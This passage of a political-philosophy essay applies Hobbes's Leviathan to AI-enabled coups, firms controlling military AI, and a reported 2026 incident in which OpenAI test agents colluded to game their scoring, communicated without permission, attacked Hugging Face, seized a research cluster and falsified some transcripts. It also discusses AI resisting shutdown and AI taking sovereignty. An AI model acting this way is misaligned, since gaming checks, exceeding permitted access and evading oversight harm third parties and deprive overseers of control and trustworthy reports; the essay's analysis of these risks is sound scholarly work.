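This matters more when the author is the sovereign, because Hobbes holds that subjects authorise everything their sovereign does. Suppose a ministry's AI arrests a thousand people whom no official told it to arrest. The subjects have not authorised the arrests through their sovereign, because the sovereign did not make them. But the government could still approve them afterwards. In *A Review, and Conclusion* of *Leviathan*, Hobbes allows a man to put down a sudden rebellion and get the sovereign's approval later. An embarrassed government might well approve its AI's mistakes rather than admit it had lost control of the AI.

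### Officials who seize the state

Suppose that a few officials use AI systems loyal to them to overthrow the government, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Hobbes condemns the attempt. In chapter 15 he answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he would benefit. Hobbes says rebellion is against reason because a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the sovereignty, and because a rebel who does win it teaches others to take it from him in the same way. AI weakens both reasons. A plotter who controlled the army's AI might reasonably expect to win, and could then use surveillance to stop anyone from copying him. Hobbes could still call the plot unjust, but he would have a weaker case that it was also foolish, which he wanted to show of all injustice.

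In the *Review*, Hobbes adds a law of nature requiring everyone to do what he can in war to protect the authority that protects him in peace.

But in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that subjects' obligation lasts "as long, and no longer", than the sovereign's power to protect them. The *Review* says they come to owe obedience to a victor when they are free to submit and do so, either in words or by living openly under his protection. Victory alone does not create this duty, since a prisoner in chains is still an enemy and may escape if he can. An ordinary subject is free to submit once his means of life are within the enemy's guards and garrisons, but a soldier must wait until his own side can no longer keep the field and feed him.

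This was a practical question in England when Hobbes wrote. Parliament's side had won the civil war and executed Charles I in January 1649. A year later the new republic required all adult men to promise to be faithful to a commonwealth "without a King or House of Lords". Many had earlier sworn loyalty to the king, and pamphleteers argued about whether they could make the new promise honestly. Hobbes says he added his explanation because recent English books showed that people still did not understand when a subject becomes obliged to a conqueror. He even argues that royalists who submit help the enemy less than those who refuse, because the enemy takes only part of their estates instead of all.

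The doctrine also suited Hobbes. He had lived in Paris since 1640, and *Leviathan* made the royalists so angry that he sought the protection of the republic. In 1656 he boasted that the book had persuaded a thousand gentlemen to obey the new government in good conscience. None of this makes the doctrine wrong. It gave people on the losing side an honourable way to stop fighting, and without one a civil war might continue until they were all dead.

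Hobbes's rule for when citizens may submit to a conqueror would work less well after a coup with AI. Suppose a defence minister's machines arrest the legislature on Monday night. On Tuesday some judges and regiments are still resisting, and Hobbes would want citizens to help them. By Friday the minister's drones patrol every city and the shops are full, so anyone who goes to work as usual has arguably submitted to him. Charles I's opponents needed years of fighting to gain that much control, but with AI the duty to resist might last less than a week. Hobbes's stricter rule for soldiers would not help, because it was meant for people who had enlisted, and most of the minister's force would be machines.

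Hobbes would not let the citizens object that the minister was a tyrant, either. He writes in the *Review* that "tyranny" means the same as "sovereignty", except that people who say "tyranny" are angry with the ruler. He thinks a state that tolerates open hatred of tyranny is tolerating hatred of government in general. He also thinks that hardly any commonwealth began in a way that anyone could justify in conscience. If the right to rule depended on a just beginning, the kings of England would have had to show that William the Conqueror had fought for a good cause.

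That is a sensible reason not to reopen a conquest nearly six centuries old, but it doesn't show that people should treat last Friday's coup the same way. Hobbes can still condemn what the minister does. He says that when King David had Uriah killed, David sinned against God but did not wrong Uriah. So subjects may think their new ruler is wicked, but they have no right to remove him for it.

Hobbes does release people from the duty to obey if they are not "trusted with the liberty" of their bodies, such as prisoners. He probably wouldn't count people under total surveillance as prisoners, because he defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles to movement and thinks a person who acts out of fear still acts freely. People would owe the minister nothing if his drones kept them locked in their homes, but they could owe him full obedience if the drones let them walk about while recording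 every word.

### A firm the army cannot do without

A firm could gain the same power without anyone attempting a coup. Suppose an army comes to run on one firm's AI, which the firm can change or withdraw. If the government could no longer enforce its orders against the firm, the militia test suggests that the firm is already sovereign in fact. Hobbes wrote in *De Cive*, an earlier book, that all judgement in a city belongs to "him who hath the swords".

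*Cyber security and the Leviathan* (Da Silva, 2022) quotes that line in a study of 18 businesses based in Britain, most of them multinational. Da Silva interviewed 15 heads of information security and six other senior people, and concluded that corporate security departments serve the state's interests as well as their employers'. But he notes that a multinational company is not subject to any single sovereign. A government taking over such a firm could seize the data centres on its own territory but would need other governments' help to reach the rest.

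A firm that can only refuse requests, however, is not a sovereign. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk refused a request to extend its coverage for a drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. He could obstruct a military operation but could not command Ukrainian soldiers. In chapter 16 Hobbes says that a body in which every member can veto the rest often becomes "a mute person", unfit to govern, especially in wartime. An army that needs a firm's consent may likewise find that nobody can decide, which Hobbes feared at least as much as a bad decision.

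A firm that secretly trained the army's models to obey its director would have much more than a veto. But it is unclear whether people would owe the director obedience. For Hobbes, people owe obedience to whoever protects them, and the director would control the force that protected them. Yet Hobbes also requires them to submit, and they cannot submit to a ruler they do not know about. They would go on obeying ministers who could do nothing without the director. Hobbes says that a captured king keeps his right to rule, and that his subjects should obey the magistrates he appointed. By analogy, the ministers would keep the right to command while the director had the power. A government could be in this position for years without finding out.

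### Agents that nobody sent

In the third case, the AI obeys neither the firm nor the government. The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that this can happen. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had reduced some of the usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from the internet and one another. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for other agents and began looking for ways to cheat together.

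Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. The attack did not help them, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scoring program did not make.

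OpenAI owned these agents and the computers they ran on, but for part of July it did not know what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff repaired the damaged system, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, reporting that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

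After the attack, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July started an investigation, and the next day staff connected the activity with the attack, which Hugging Face had made public on the 16th. OpenAI then stopped the tests and isolated the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had owned its agents throughout but had lost command of some of them for about eleven days. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", which in Hobbes's terms are acts without an author.

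The agents also cooperated better than Hobbes would have expected of people without a common power. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others waited when an agent asked them to, and some risked failing their own tasks in experiments so that the rest could learn from the results. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

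They also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. But they were more like Hobbes's bees and ants than his quarrelsome humans, probably because many of them needed the same thing and none seemed to care about honour. A government could not count on disobedient AI systems to fall out with each other, as conspirators often do.

The evidence has limits. OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events up to 13 July, so they did not investigate the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out this restriction. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training either, so what we know about the missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI. The researchers had to use often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records, and the agents under investigation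 had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts checked.

These agents had weaker safeguards than publicly released models, so we can't assume that a released model would behave like this. But METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

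### Could an AI keep a covenant?

Hobbes's remedy for war is a covenant. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he says that nobody can make a covenant with animals, because they do not understand speech and so cannot accept or transfer a right. Language is less of an obstacle to covenants with AI. The agents in July made requests of one another, gave and withheld permission, and offered help in exchange for help. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems understand what they write, but they can at least give the outward signs of agreement.

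It is less clear why an AI would keep its word. Hobbes holds that words alone do not bind anyone, but that they can be strengthened by fear of the consequences of breaking a promise or by pride in not needing to break it. He considers such pride too rare to rely on, so he relies on fear. In chapter 13 he puts the fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace.

An AI agent may have no such fear, because its run will end anyway and other copies of the same model will carry on. A threat to shut it down could still work if the AI had an aim it could not pursue while switched off, but that aim would also give it a reason to make itself hard to switch off. Hobbes assumes that even the strongest person is vulnerable to the weakest, whereas an AI running in many data centres might not be vulnerable to anyone.

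AI companies mostly rely on training, which changes a model's behaviour without threats. They are in effect trying to make a model that keeps its word even when it could get away with breaking it, a trait Hobbes thought too rare to count on. If they could do this reliably, governments would have much less need of force. But OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that the training had reinforced the cheating.

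Even a willing AI might not be able to make promises for other systems. For Hobbes, a multitude becomes one person only when a single representative acts for all its members with the consent of each. The 1,200 agents had an organiser but no such representative. A negotiator who got one agent to promise to stop would have had no reason to expect the others to stop.

Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so he cannot call a disobedient AI unjust if it has made no covenant. It would be an enemy rather than a rebel, more like a wolf than a mutinous regiment. That makes some decisions easier, because the state would not have to try the AI before destroying it.

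Suppose an AI took control of a country's defence and policing and kept good order. The old government could no longer protect anyone, so its subjects' duty to it would end. If the AI could not make covenants, they would owe it nothing either, and would be in a state of nature with a far stronger power. If it could make covenants, they might owe it obedience because they lived openly under its protection. An AI that could make a binding agreement with us could therefore also become our sovereign. Hobbes would object that a sovereign has to be a man or an assembly, but his argument for obedience depends on who provides protection, and he gives no reason why the protector must be human.

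### States and companies as earlier machines

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, argues that states and corporations are powerful artificial agents that people have lived with for centuries. People built them to make life safer and richer, and they have largely done so, but they have also fought world wars and damaged the environment. Runciman starts from the opening of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes compares the state to a machine that moves by itself, such as a watch, and calls it an artificial man. Runciman calls the changes that modern states and companies brought the "First Singularity", and thinks AI may bring a second.

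The comparison helps explain the events of July. Runciman points out that an organisation can act without anyone in it having a full view of what it is doing. OpenAI employees knew in May about behaviour whose importance the leaders handling the July breakdown had not understood, so the company went on running its tests as if nobody had noticed. A government that bought the firm would have its own departments, and they might also fail to talk to each other. Runciman asks what would happen if the power of the state joined with that of the computer in ways that people could not control, and absorption would bring that combination closer.

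Runciman says the state is not really a robot, and he rejects the historian George Dyson's suggestion that Hobbes was describing something like a distributed brain. Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own. It is stronger than its members but no cleverer, and he wanted it to work even with a fool in charge. An AI model, by contrast, can do intellectual work that its owners cannot do or check.

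The comparison is also weaker on control, because states and companies are made of people. An official can refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it, and a court can question the person who gave it. A judge can send a corporation's directors to prison, even if the corporation itself has no body to kick and no soul to damn. Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), a review of the book, repeats that complaint from Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century judge and politician. Most of what we know about controlling large organisations is how to influence the people inside them, and the swarm had no people inside it.

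Another reviewer, Blake Smith, takes Runciman to mean that states and corporations will be our best means of restraining AI. That is plausible, since no one else has enough power. Kirkus Reviews takes some comfort in thinking that AI is unlikely to master the world without corporations and governments to guide it. This is less comforting after July, when the agents, which needed a company to build them and pay for their computing, attacked another company without anyone's guidance.

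### A firm's fault or a machine's

One could conclude that private firms cannot be trusted with such systems while they compete. OpenAI resumed its tests within days of a serious breakdown, and a company that fears its rivals has an obvious reason not to wait. Similar incidents at every major firm suggest a cause common to all of them.

But competition may not be the main thing they share. OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. A laboratory without competitors could produce the same faults if it trained its models the same way. Competition might explain why nobody stopped to investigate sooner, though neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers established this. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs after the incident, even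 though it still had rivals.

The opposite conclusion is that a state would inherit the same fault and put more force behind it. Right after a takeover, the government would have the same models and, at best, the same staff. It would also have reasons to connect the models to weapons and police records. When OpenAI told Hugging Face that nobody had ordered its agents' attack, people believed it. If 700 agents belonging to a defence ministry broke into a foreign company's computers, the foreign government might not believe the same explanation, because states often deny attacks they have ordered. It could retaliate before anyone discovered the truth.

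Supporters of absorption can reply that a state could be more careful than a company. It could keep its models on military networks disconnected from the internet, and it would not go bankrupt if it paused for six months. These advantages are real, but OpenAI also thought it had isolated its agents, and a ministry racing China would face its own pressure to resume the tests. The ministry could also classify the whole incident, so that outside experts could not learn from it.

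The case against absorption is stronger, because changing the owner does not correct any of the four patterns OpenAI found. The July incident is a better argument for giving a government the power to inspect firms and stop their tests than for state ownership. That power would have been useless until somebody told the government what the agents were doing, so firms would also need a legal duty to report such behaviour when they first see it. OpenAI decided which dates the outside researchers could examine. A government with authority over the firm could have set those dates without owning any of it. If it had owned the firm, it would have been setting the limits of an inquiry into its own conduct.
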